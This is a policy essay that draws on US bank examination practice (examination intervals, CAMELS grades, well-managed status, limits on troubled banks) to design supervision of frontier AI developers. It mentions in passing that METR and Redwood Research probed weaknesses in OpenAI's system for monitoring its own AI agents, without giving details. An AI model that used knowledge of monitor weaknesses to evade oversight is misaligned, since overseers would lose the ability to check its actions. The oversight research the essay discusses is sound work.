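Every insured bank must have a full on-site examination, covering all six components, at least once every 12 months. Its regulator may extend the interval to 18 months if the bank meets all of these conditions, which the FDIC lists for the banks it supervises:

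- its assets are below a set limit
- it is well capitalised
- its latest composite rating is 1 or 2
- its latest management component is 1 or 2
- it is not subject to a formal enforcement proceeding or order
- nobody has acquired control of it in the past 12 months.

The two conditions about grades resemble the legal test of "well managed". A small bank that falls to a 3 on either grade loses the extension, so its next examination may come six months sooner. A bank above the asset limit must be examined at least every 12 months, whatever its grade. The regulator can always examine a bank more often than the law requires.

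Most of the extra attention for weak banks happens between full examinations. Most banks graded 4 or 5, and some graded 3, are under an enforcement action, and FDIC examiners should normally return to banks under such an action within six months for a limited review. They check whether managers understand what the action requires and are carrying it out, and they concentrate on the main cause of the bank's problems. They can also change the grades during the review, so a bank that has fixed a problem need not wait for the next full examination. State examiners may alternate examinations with the FDIC at banks graded 1 or 2, and at banks graded 3 that are stable or improving, but not at those graded 4 or 5.

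Supervisors also monitor banks off-site between examinations. In the mid-1980s the FDIC required a visit or an off-site review at least once a year for banks graded 1 or 2, every six months for those graded 3 and every three months for those graded 4 or 5. In its current manual, the FDIC tells examiners to telephone, write and visit as necessary.

Congress has raised the asset limit for the 18-month examination cycle several times. An increase from $500 million to $1 billion made an estimated 611 more institutions eligible (ABA Banking Journal, 2016). The limit later rose to $3 billion. The agencies said in 2018 that the longer cycle should not appreciably raise the risk of failure at small banks with simple operations (ABA Banking Journal, 2018).

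On 10 September 2026 the three federal banking agencies issued an interim final rule that raised the limit again, to $6 billion. The 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act required the change, according to the OCC's *Agencies Reduce Regulatory Burden for Community Banks* (2026). The other conditions remain, and the agencies will keep monitoring these banks off-site. Regulators estimate that as many as 188 more banks may qualify (Sanneh, *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*, 2026). If all of them moved to the longer cycle, the agencies would conduct about 125 full examinations of them a year instead of 188.

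### What happened when examiners came less often

The United States has already tried much longer intervals between examinations. *Bank Examination and Enforcement*, a chapter in the FDIC's history of the banking crises of the 1980s and early 1990s, describes how regulators came to rely on computer analysis of banks' quarterly reports. They expected this to let them visit healthy banks less often and concentrate on weak ones. By 1985 the FDIC allowed 36 months between examinations of banks graded 1 or 2, and up to five years for the smaller ones.

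Hiring freezes reduced the number of federal and state examiners by 14 percent between 1979 and 1984. Annual examinations fell from about 12,267 in 1981 to 8,312 in 1985. Over roughly the same period, the number of banks graded 4 or 5 rose from 217 to 1,140.

| Composite rating | Average days between examinations, 1979 | 1986 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 392 | 845 | 380 |
| 2 | 396 | 656 | 357 |
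| 3 | 338 | 407 | 296 |
| 4 | 285 | 363 | 279 |
| 5 | 257 | 313 | 245 |
| All banks | 379 | 609 | 354 |

The interval between examinations more than doubled for the best-rated banks, as the regulators intended. But it also grew by about a fifth for the worst-rated banks, because there were too few examiners to inspect them more often as planned. In 1991 Congress again required annual examinations for all but small, highly rated banks.

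Old grades were often wrong. Of the 1,617 banks that failed between 1980 and 1994, 565 had a good grade (1 or 2) two years before they failed, and 194 of those grades were more than a year old. The share with a 1 or 2 was 36 percent among all failed banks with a grade on file, and 26 percent among those with a grade less than a year old. Recent examinations therefore helped, but they still missed many banks that were two years from failure.

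Less frequent visits also made the off-site monitoring worse. Examiners check on site whether a bank has reported its bad loans honestly, and with fewer of those checks, the figures used in the computer models became less reliable. Supervising AI developers mainly through automated data feeds could create the same problem.

The FDIC calls the staff cuts a public policy failure. It says it is reasonable to assume that more examinations would have reduced the insurance fund's losses, but concedes that this can't be shown empirically. Texas had both the steepest fall in examinations and a collapsing regional economy, so a simple comparison of states can't separate the two causes.

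### Whether inspection changes what banks do

Finding a weak bank sooner helps only if someone then acts. Two academic studies come closer to measuring how supervision affects banks' conduct.

In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied what happened when thrifts, savings institutions that mainly made home loans, lost supervisory attention. Thrifts then had their own federal supervisor with regional offices. In 1983 the office responsible for five south-central states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and roughly three-quarters of its supervisory staff left rather than move. The thrifts had not caused this, so the researchers could compare them with institutions that had kept their supervisors. The thrifts that lost supervisory attention took more risk, grew faster and failed more often, and their failures were more costly.

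The study is good evidence that supervision restrains risk-taking, at least among firms with a strong motive to gamble. Many thrifts in the 1980s had little capital left to lose, and insured depositors had no reason to leave. But the thrifts lost most of their supervisors at once, a much bigger change than moving from a 12-month to an 18-month examination cycle. The study also can't separate the effect of examinations from that of the advice, warnings and orders that the same staff would have issued.

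Using records of how Federal Reserve supervisors spend their time, Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser showed in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020) that the largest banking companies in each Federal Reserve district get more attention than their size and risk would explain. A company might be among the five largest in one district, while a near-identical company in a district with bigger banks is not. The researchers matched such pairs and found that the companies that received more attention had less risky loans and less volatile results, and suffered less in downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn less.

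That last result is encouraging for anyone designing such a system, because extra attention seems to have reduced risk without the slower growth and reduced lending that Beyhaghi and colleagues found after harsh grades. But the matching can't rule out that being the biggest company in a district affects a bank in some other way. The companies were also large rather than poorly graded, and hours of attention are not the same as frequency of examination. Nobody appears to have isolated the effect of the actual rule, under which a bank is examined sooner because its grade fell.

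### What an examiner would inspect at an AI developer

A bank examiner starts with loan files and accounts. The closest equivalent at a frontier AI developer is its models, including unreleased ones that the company uses internally. Examiners would need to run them, preferably with and without the safeguards that customers encounter.

Examiners of an AI developer would also need its safety tests and the raw results, but they would not have to repeat every test. The FDIC tells its examiners to test a bank's own audit work rather than duplicate it, and to do more testing where the bank's controls are weak. Examiners of an AI developer could similarly rerun a sample of its tests, and rerun more if their results differed from the developer's.

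Incident logs would show what went wrong after the tests. Because the developer chooses what goes into its summaries, examiners would compare the official list of incidents with the underlying alerts and transcripts. This would go further than the incident reports that some state and EU rules require. Finally, examiners would interview staff without their managers present. An engineer may know things that are unlikely to be in a file, such as that a test was rushed or that nobody reads a certain alert.

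For a thorough investigation of a single incident, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder. The investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned fix addresses the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower first investigation to establish basic facts.

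### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The nearest thing so far to a bank-style examination of a frontier developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff into the work between 12 August and 29 October and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. Its team saw internal data on training, computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a passage from the report quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

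METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version of the same document was just below 2, and that it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's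 early warning threshold. A difference like that can change a grade, and only someone with access to the private report could have seen it.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from what METR published. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, but readers largely have to trust METR's judgment.

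The public never sees a bank's examination report, so secrecy alone does not make METR's review weaker than a bank examination. But a bank examiner's unredacted findings go to an authority that can act on them, whereas METR has no power over Anthropic and published for readers who could not see the evidence. An AI supervisor could accept the same redactions in public and still use the full report to set a grade.

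A more serious difference is that Anthropic controlled the scope of METR's review. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through. A bank can't remove a subject from its own examination, and if its staff obstruct FDIC examiners, the regional office steps in. METR also noted that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies, and disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR took no payment for the work, which removes one conflict of interest, but these two remain.

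METR also cannot insist on a return visit. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several, and OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working system, but METR has not verified the fixes. When a bank is under an enforcement action, its supervisor normally checks the bank's fixes within six months.

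### The auditors due by 31 December 2026

On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump, agreeing to regular outside scrutiny. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals.

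By 31 December each company must form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

None of these deadlines involves a grade, and Faisal reports that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. An auditor's criticism would have no automatic effect on what the company pays, how soon the auditor returns or what the company may do next. Because each company hires its own auditor, it could replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one unless the standards prevent this.

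The auditors could still become useful to a later supervisor. Bank examiners review the work of banks' external auditors and decide how far to rely on it. If a legislature created an AI supervisor, it could require the auditors to send the supervisor their full reports, bar companies from dismissing an auditor without giving the supervisor a reason, and let examiners decide the grade. Companies that had spent a year working with an auditor would at least have records in a form outsiders could check.

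### How quickly a grade goes stale

A 12-month examination cycle suits banks because most of them change slowly, but frontier models change quickly. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic's models now improve as much in 12 months as they previously did in 24. At the top of METR's range, they would improve as much in 12 months as they previously did in 36 months, the interval the FDIC allowed between examinations of healthy banks in the mid-1980s. Benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to danger, but they do indicate how much the models will have changed by the next examination.

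The time an examination takes adds to the problem. METR (2026) published its review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It published its review of the August report on 5 November. Between the August report and that review, METR also published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, according to METR's *Updates*.

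The next table assumes a developer that produces a new frontier model every four months and a supervisor that needs three months to turn evidence into a grade. The average age of the evidence behind the current grade is then three months plus half the interval between examinations.

| Months between full examinations | Average age of the evidence, in months | Greatest age, in months | New models since the evidence, on average |
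|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 12 | 21 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 9 | 15 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 1.1 |

On a 12-month cycle, the grade would usually describe a developer as it was two models ago. Examining the developer every three months would quadruple the number of examinations but only halve the average age of the evidence. Cutting the delay from three months to one would lower every average in the table by two months without any extra examinations. A supervisor should therefore prioritize shortening the delay over examining more often, for instance by keeping examiners permanently on site. The FDIC already examines some larger and more complex banks continuously, doing targeted reviews throughout the year and assigning a full set of grades at the end.

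### Inspections triggered by events

The alternative is to inspect when something changes, which bank supervisors do in addition to their scheduled examinations. The FDIC examines a bank within 12 months of a change of control and normally visits a new bank within its first six months. A newly insured bank also needs approval before it departs materially from its business plan, and asset growth 25 percent above or below the projection can count as a material departure.

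METR already schedules its work with developers more around events than at fixed intervals. Its published reviews in 2026 came before model releases or after company risk reports, but they all depended on the companies' cooperation. A statutory trigger for reviews would remove that dependence.

A new training run is the obvious trigger for an inspection. At the start of the run, examiners can check the data centre's security and the plans for testing, but they have no finished model to test. They can test the model once the run ends, but the developer's staff may begin using it immediately. Two short inspections, one at the start and one at the end, would probably find more than a long one after release.

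Developers could also avoid the trigger by continuing to train an existing model and calling the result an update. A second trigger based on test scores would catch some of these cases. The supervisor could keep a fixed set of tests and inspect whenever any model, released or not, improved by more than a specified amount. It would have to replace the tests regularly, since models eventually score so well on them that further progress doesn't show.

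Serious incidents should also trigger an inspection. The main danger is that staff will hide incidents or describe them as minor to avoid one. The penalty for hiding an incident must therefore be much worse than the inspection, and examiners must sample the raw logs often enough that they are likely to find what was hidden.

Inspections triggered only by events will miss slow decline. A security team may lose its best people over a year, or a backlog of unread alerts may grow, without any single event that requires a report. An AI scheme should therefore set a fixed maximum interval between inspections for every developer and add inspections after specified events. A poor grade could shorten the interval and lower the threshold at which an event triggers an inspection. A poor grade should also guarantee a follow-up visit by a set date, because otherwise a developer that had fixed its faults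 would remain under penalties for no reason.

A good grade should not let a frontier developer go longer between inspections. US law allows this only for well-graded banks with less than $6 billion in assets, whose failure the insurance fund can absorb. A developer whose model could cause very large losses is more like the largest banks, which are not allowed longer gaps.

Few examiners would be needed by banking standards. METR's work at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks on one main question. A full examination covering five subjects of that size would occupy about three people for a year, so examining six developers twice a year would take about 36 people. Finding them would be harder than paying for them, because a bank examiner needs three to five years of training and AI developers would compete for anyone with the right skills.

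A supervisor short of staff would also be tempted to move its best people to the developers with the worst grades. The FDIC did this in the 1980s. Experienced examiners from the Northeast routinely spent a quarter of their time on troubled banks elsewhere, shortly before a banking crisis began in New England.

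## Restricting mergers, new activities and managers at poorly graded banks

Some rules limit a poorly graded bank's freedom to buy a competitor or enter a new business, in addition to the higher premium and earlier examination it faces. These limits depend mostly on whether the bank has the legal status called "well managed." For the worst-graded banks, the rules also cover the choice and pay of executives.

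### What counts as well managed

The Bank Holding Company Act defines "well managed" at 12 U.S.C. 1841(o)(9). An examined bank or company meets the definition if it has a composite rating of 1 or 2 and, where examiners grade management separately, at least a satisfactory grade for management (OpenJurist, *12 U.S.C. § 1841*). A bank with a 3 for management therefore fails the test even if its composite is a 2.

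The grades may come from the latest examination or from a later review, so a bank can lose or regain the status between full examinations. If a company has never been graded, the Federal Reserve decides whether the company's managerial resources are satisfactory. An AI scheme would need a similar rule for new developers, because one could train a dangerous model before being examined.

Supervisors are making it harder for a bank to fail the test because of its management grade alone. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026), its examiners now give less priority to faults in procedure or documentation. Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* that the two agencies adopted standards in August that tell their examiners to focus on material financial risks. In its May notice in the Federal Register, the FFIEC also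 asked whether a bank with satisfactory grades on everything else should only rarely get a 3 or worse for management.

Under such a policy, fewer banks would lose permissions over paperwork, but more would keep them despite real management weaknesses that had not yet shown up in their accounts. Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, thinks the changes would cause regulators to miss clear signs of future problems. The Federal Reserve has separately loosened the test for the largest holding companies, and more of them now have the status, according to American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*.

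### What the status allows

Most companies that own a US bank may engage only in banking and closely related activities. Since 1999, a company has been able to become a financial holding company if all its banks are well managed and have capital ratios high enough to count as well capitalised. It may then also underwrite securities and insurance and buy stakes in ordinary businesses as investments. In 2010, Congress extended both conditions to the parent company.

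eCFR's *Financial Holding Companies* allows a financial holding company to start any activity on the permitted list, or buy a company engaged only in those activities, without asking the Federal Reserve first. It must report the move within 30 days. It may also buy a company with some unrelated business if permitted activities account for at least 85 percent of the target's revenue and assets. It then has two years to sell, close or adapt the rest.

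Even a company with this freedom needs approval to buy a bank or more than 5 percent of a savings association. Since 2010, it has also needed approval to buy a nonbank financial company with more than $10 billion in assets.

When a company does need permission, a good grade can shorten the wait. The Federal Reserve must act within 12 business days on certain nonbank acquisitions by well-run companies, while an ordinary notice can take 60 days. At the OCC, a straightforward merger application from a well-graded bank counts as approved on the 15th day after the public comment period closes, unless the agency removes it from the fast track. The OCC abolished that procedure in 2024 and restored it in 2025.

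The Federal Reserve may approve a holding company's purchase of a bank in another state only if the company is well capitalised and well managed. When two banks in different states merge, the resulting bank must meet the same two conditions.

### When a financial holding company loses the status

Suppose a financial holding company owns five banks, and on 1 March 2027 the smallest receives written notice of a 3 for management. The parent no longer meets the conditions for financial holding company status, even if the other four banks have perfect grades. The deadlines below come from the eCFR, and the example assumes that the Federal Reserve sends its own notice on 20 March.

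| Step | Deadline in the rule | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The company reports the problem to the Federal Reserve | 15 days after it learns of the grade | 16 March |
| The Federal Reserve notifies the company that it is out of compliance | None; it may act before or after the company reports | 20 March |
| The company signs an agreement to correct the fault | 45 days after it receives that notice, unless the Federal Reserve allows longer | 4 May |
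| The company corrects the fault | 180 days after it receives that notice, unless the Federal Reserve allows longer | 16 September |
| The Federal Reserve may order the company to sell its banks | Any time after the cure period ends | From 17 September |

Lawyers call the document a section 4(m) agreement, after the part of the Bank Holding Company Act that requires it. It must list the specific actions the company will take and a date for each, and the Federal Reserve must find it acceptable. These agreements are normally confidential, so outsiders may learn of one only if the company mentions it to investors.

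After the Federal Reserve gives notice, the company needs prior approval to start a new activity or buy shares in another company under its wider powers, until the Federal Reserve decides that the company has fixed the fault. It can still apply to do things that any bank holding company may do. The Federal Reserve may also impose any further conditions it thinks appropriate on the company or any affiliate. These conditions could burden a company more than the automatic approval requirement, because they can cover existing business.

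A company ordered to sell its banks can instead keep them and give up the activities that only financial holding companies may conduct. The ultimate penalty is therefore losing the privilege of doing both.

The 180-day limit is also fairly flexible. A parallel rule in the eCFR gives state member banks that own financial subsidiaries the same extendable period, and the OCC has a similar arrangement for national banks. HSBC's main US bank signed an agreement of this kind with the OCC in December 2012 and was still subject to it in 2015. The Federal Reserve does not appear to have publicly ordered any company to sell its banks on this ground. A company can reasonably expect a long period of restrictions, but probably does not expect to be broken up.

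A poor grade under the Community Reinvestment Act, which measures service to local communities, bars the company from starting the new activities or buying companies engaged in them, with no provision for special approval. However, the company faces no 180-day deadline or forced sale. The bar ends only when every bank in the group has a satisfactory grade at its latest examination. A company that fixes the problem in a month may have to wait much longer for an examiner to confirm it.

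Under the Federal Reserve's newer principles, supervisors should not keep a finding open just to see whether a repair lasts, according to PwC's *Fed supervisory principles, final small business data rule and more* (2026). They should normally rely on the bank's internal auditors, if competent, and can issue a new finding if the repair fails. This shortens the wait for an honest company but makes it easier to pass with a temporary fix. Closing a finding doesn't by itself raise the grade, so examiners would still have to update the grade.

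### What the law forbids and what supervisors discourage

The statutes allow a company that is not well managed to expand in many ways, but most of these are unavailable in practice. The Federal Reserve (2014) expects an organisation with a less than satisfactory grade to resolve the underlying problems before it asks to expand in any way, including by merging, buying assets, starting new activities or opening branches. It set out this policy in a letter, SR 14-2, which it does not appear to have replaced.

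| Plan of a company that is not well managed | Position in law | Position of supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Continue its existing business | Allowed, subject to any conditions the Federal Reserve imposes | No general objection |
| Start a new activity reserved for financial holding companies | Forbidden without prior approval | Discouraged |
| Buy a bank in another state | Forbidden | No discretion to allow it |
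| Buy a bank in its home state | Allowed with the approval that every buyer needs | Discouraged, with a narrow exception |
| Open a branch | Allowed with the usual approval | Discouraged, with a narrow exception |

A bank with good composite and management grades may count as well managed in law even if its grade for capital is poor. The Federal Reserve goes further than this statutory test and generally looks unfavourably on expansion by such a bank.

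To qualify for the exception, an organisation with a 3 must show convincingly that the deal would make it stronger and would not distract its managers or worsen existing problems. It must also have made notable progress on its supervisors' concerns. If a bank's fault is poor service to its community, the Federal Reserve may allow a new branch that would help correct it, a remedy that a ban on all expansion would prevent.

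The Federal Reserve rarely refuses an application formally, because its staff warn the applicant before recommending denial and the applicant usually withdraws. Companies filed about 7,000 applications and notices with the Federal Reserve from 2009 to 2012 and withdrew about 700. In more than a third of those withdrawals, the staff had found problems serious enough to recommend denial. Those cases number at least 230, or roughly 3 percent of all filings, excluding companies that never applied because their supervisors had advised against it.

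Informal discouragement is flexible and avoids a public fight. But a company that withdraws its application has no decision to appeal, and the public sees only that it withdrew. The Federal Reserve responded in 2014 by promising to report twice a year how many applications were withdrawn and the main reasons. A supervisor of AI developers that relied on informal pressure should publish at least as much, particularly because there would be too few developers for anyone to detect unequal treatment from the totals alone.

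### Delay as the main penalty

For most banks, then, a good grade speeds up decisions on mergers and new activities, while a poor one delays them but lets most existing business continue. In a speech quoted by the law firm Orrick (2026), the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman said that a slow merger decision can reduce the target bank's value, unsettle its staff and customers, and delay joining the two banks' systems. A seller with two offers may prefer the buyer that can close sooner, even at a lower price.

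This penalty is heavier when ordinary merger reviews are slow, because the fast track then saves more time. The median review of a merger involving a bank with less than $1 billion in assets took 40 percent longer in 2024 than in 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed Aims to Speed Up Bank Merger Reviews With Better Tracking* (2026). Slow reviews also penalise well-graded banks whose deals don't qualify for the fast track. The Federal Reserve has since promised faster reviews, and in July the House Financial Services Committee (2026) urged it to shorten them further. If ordinary applications become nearly as quick as expedited ones, a good grade will give banks less advantage, and only the outright bars will keep their full effect.

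Losing the right to buy other banks also has no effect on a bank with no plans to expand, such as a small one content to stay in its home county. It matters a great deal to an acquisitive company, whether or not the company's fault has anything to do with acquisitions.

Existing business also changes. Kupiec and colleagues (2017), cited in the Federal Register notice, found much lower loan growth at downgraded banks after controlling for some other factors, even though no statute bars such banks from making ordinary loans. This fits what Beyhaghi and colleagues found after harsh grades.

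### What a 4 or 5 adds

Under the Federal Reserve's rules, a bank or holding company is in "troubled condition" if it has a composite rating of 4 or 5. One with a better rating also qualifies if a formal order requires it to improve its finances or if the Federal Reserve tells it in writing that it is in troubled condition. The other banking agencies have similar definitions.

A troubled institution must give its supervisor 30 days' notice before it appoints a director or senior executive, or moves an executive to a different senior post. Subpart H of the Federal Reserve's main rule on holding companies sets out the procedure and the grounds for disapproval (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023). The supervisor may object if the candidate's competence, experience, character or integrity suggests that the appointment would harm depositors or the public. It can extend its review by up to 60 days.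 The candidate may start if the supervisor does not object in time, and in an emergency the supervisor can let someone start immediately.

The procedure applies to new managers and does not remove existing ones, even if they caused the bank's problems. To remove an executive by order, an agency must generally prove that the executive committed misconduct, that it had a harmful effect or brought personal gain, and that it involved dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. This is much harder than objecting to a candidate. But supervisors can press the board to act. In the FFIEC's proposed definitions, new or stronger management "may be necessary" at a bank with a management grade of 4 and is "likely necessary" at one with a 5.

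Federal law also restricts severance payments, which the FDIC calls golden parachutes. A troubled bank generally may not pay an executive for leaving, even under a contract it signed when it was healthy. The exceptions include ordinary severance plans that treat staff alike and pay no more than a year's salary. With the regulators' consent, a bank may also promise severance to someone it hires to rescue it, because good candidates might otherwise refuse to join a bank that could fail within months.

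The agency usually takes formal enforcement action as well. It may order the bank to raise capital, hire qualified managers or stop certain lending, and it can fine the bank for disobeying. Such an order can address the bank's particular fault, unlike the automatic consequences of a grade.

Poorly graded banks also find it harder to borrow from the central bank. Reserve Banks generally offer their standard loans, called primary credit, to banks graded 1 to 3. A bank graded 4 usually has to use secondary credit, and a bank graded 5 always does. A formula sets the secondary credit rate half a percentage point above the primary rate, which adds only about $42,000 to the cost of a 30-day, $100 million loan. The other terms matter more, since secondary credit is usually overnight and a bank can't use it to expand. A bank graded 5 also generally can't borrow for more than 60 days in any 120-day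 period unless its regulator certifies that it is viable.

The 2026 revision would change when all these controls begin. Because the proposed text reserves a 4 for banks with deficient financial performance, supervisors would usually gain a say over new executives only after the bank had begun to deteriorate. Banks often decline over years, so supervisors might still have time to act. With an AI developer, the first visible damage could be a disaster, so drafters should let weak management alone trigger the equivalent controls.

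### Permissions for AI developers

Bank law can use permission as a reward because it prohibits certain activities by default. A company that owns a bank may not freely sell insurance or trade securities, but a good grade lifts the restriction. An AI developer can generally enter any lawful business without permission, so a status like "well managed" would not benefit it until a legislature required permission for something valuable, most obviously releasing a new model.

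Acquisitions are a smaller danger. A developer with poor security that buys a competitor may bring the competitor's models under its own weaker protections. Requiring poorly graded developers to get approval for such purchases would limit this danger directly. Following the exception in SR 14-2, the supervisor could still approve a deal that would correct the developer's poor security, such as the purchase of a security company.

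But technology companies can get much of what they want from a merger without merging. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and paid to license its models, and Google made a similar arrangement with Character.AI. A merger restriction would therefore have to cover licensing a frontier model and hiring a whole team, as well as ordinary acquisitions. It would have to stop well short of individual hires, or it would keep engineers at companies they wanted to leave.

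The 180-day cure period would also need to change, because a developer that produces a frontier model every four months would finish one or two in that time. A supervisor could allow 180 days for rebuilding a security team, but should require temporary protections within days.

### Controls on an AI developer's managers

A direct translation of the bank rule would require a developer graded 4 or 5 to notify its supervisor before filling a few named posts, including the head of safety, the head of security and whoever makes the final decision to release a model. The supervisor would have 30 days to object on grounds of competence, experience or integrity.

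The best argument for having the supervisor review candidates for these management posts is that an AI developer's grade would depend heavily on how well its managers identify and control risk. It therefore makes sense for a bad grade to affect who they are. The reviews would also take little work. Six developers with three such posts each would have only 18 posts between them, and the supervisor would review candidates only at the developers with the worst grades.

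It could also strengthen the person appointed. A chief executive would find it harder to quietly push aside a head of safety who has passed a supervisor's review and whose replacement would have to pass one. The developer could try to avoid this by changing job titles or moving the real authority elsewhere. Companies also divide safety work differently. Anthropic, for example, has given one executive the title of Responsible Scaling Officer under its own safety policy. The law should therefore define each post by its powers, such as the power to stop a release.

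But few people have the experience to run safety at a frontier developer, and a company with a bad grade will already struggle to attract them. If the supervisor took the full 90 days that bank rules allow, the post could be empty for most of the time it takes to develop a new model, which may be worse than a mediocre appointment. The developer should be able to appoint someone temporarily, and the supervisor should have to decide within the original 30 days.

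Judging candidates would also be harder than in banking. Bankers broadly agree on what a competent lending officer does, but AI researchers disagree about which dangers matter and which methods reduce them. A supervisor could reject a candidate over such a disagreement and call it a lack of competence. A government in dispute with a developer could also threaten to reject its candidates. Requiring supervisors to give written reasons and allowing a quick appeal to an independent panel would reduce these risks, although a candidate with other job offers may not wait for the appeal.

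Controls on appointments would not affect the people with the most power. Many AI companies are run by a founder who was already there before the bad grade and can overrule the head of safety. A supervisor could require the head of safety to report directly to the board, and require directors to record their reasons whenever they overrule a recommendation to delay. The founder would remain in place, but it would be harder to ignore a warning without leaving evidence.

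Managers' departures probably deserve more attention than they get in the bank rule, which is about new appointments. A head of safety who resigns or loses the job may know exactly what is wrong. Every developer, whatever its grade, should have to report such a departure within a few days and let the supervisor interview the person alone. Agreements that silence former staff would defeat the purpose of these interviews. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees either promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then abandoned the practice.

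For the same reason, copying the limit on severance would be a mistake. The bank rule stops executives from collecting severance when they leave a bank they helped to ruin. An executive who leaves an AI developer may be the one who objected, and losing a year's pay would discourage that person from resigning in protest. A limit could apply only to executives the supervisor found responsible for the poor grade.

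Bonuses for launching models are a better target. Suppose an executive will receive $2 million if a model is released by 30 June, and on 20 June the testers ask for another three weeks. Agreeing would cost the executive the bonus. A supervisor could forbid a developer graded 3 or worse from tying pay to a release date, and could require it to hold back part of any performance bonus until the model had been in use for a year without a serious incident. The supervisor could check compliance by reading employment contracts, without judging anyone's competence.

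Share ownership would limit the effect. If the same executive owns $100 million of the company's shares and a successful launch raises their price by 5 percent, the executive gains $5 million without a bonus. A supervisor could require executives to hold their shares for several years, so that they would lose money if a hurried release later went wrong. But requiring them to keep more shares would also increase what they could gain from each launch, and it would protect the public only if investors expected a serious accident to cost the company more than a delay.

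## Limiting new AI deployments by grade

A grade can limit a bank's new activities because the law lists those activities. AI developers have no such list, and a new model isn't really a new line of business, since one customer may use it to write letters and another to look for flaws in a power company's software. The nearest counterpart is a new deployment, in which a developer opens a model to a wider group of people or gives it new powers.

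### Five stages of deployment

Developers release most frontier models in steps: they use a model internally, then give a few trusted customers access, then sell access to everyone. Some models also work as agents, which can send email or spend money through a user's accounts. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can copy and run it.

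| Stage | What the developer can take back | What it can't take back | How a grade could gate the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use inside the company | Access to the model | Code and research the model has produced, including work on its successors | Well graded: notice. Poorly graded: isolated systems only, until examiners have checked them |
| Trusted customers | Access, one customer at a time | What those customers have learned or built | Well graded: the developer chooses the customers. Poorly graded: the supervisor approves the list |
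| Paid public access | Access, within hours | Output that users have saved, such as attack code | Well graded: notice. Poorly graded: approval |
| Agents on users' accounts | The agent's permissions | Payments, messages and many deletions | Well graded: notice. Poorly graded: approval for each type of action |
| Release of the weights | Nothing, in practice | Every copy | Approval for every developer |

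*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Users can remove the safeguards, and developers can't recall copies on private computers. A good grade shouldn't exempt a developer from needing approval to publish weights, because the supervisor couldn't correct a mistake afterward.

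A hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls, is much easier to withdraw, but customers who have built products on it may lose access without warning. The more people rely on a model, the more reluctant a supervisor will be to withdraw it, so the power to recall a model is a poor substitute for checking it before release.

Agents need a separate stage because a developer can deploy one without changing the underlying model. A rule that applied only to new models would not cover a developer connecting a year-old model to users' bank accounts. That step adds risk because an agent can act on its own mistakes, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does damage only if a person acts on it.

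### Gating by the company's grade

Under one possible design, a developer's grade would determine whether it needs permission to release a model. A developer graded 1 or 2 would tell the supervisor, say, 30 days before a release, send its test results, and go ahead unless the supervisor objected. A developer graded 3 or worse would have to wait for permission. Some well-graded bank owners may report a new activity after starting it, but a dangerous model could do too much harm in its first month for that rule to be sensible for AI developers.

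Notice and approval rules differ most when the supervisor does nothing. If it has too few staff to review new models, they can all be deployed under a notice rule but are all delayed under an approval rule. It therefore seems right to require only notice from developers with good grades and approval from the rest, so that the public bears the risk of a slow supervisor when the developer is well run and the developer bears it otherwise.

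Delaying a deployment would also give a developer a stronger incentive than doubling its supervisory fee. If a new model would add 10 percent to a developer's annual revenue of $20 billion, each 30 days of delay would cost it about $164 million in sales, although some customers would buy later.

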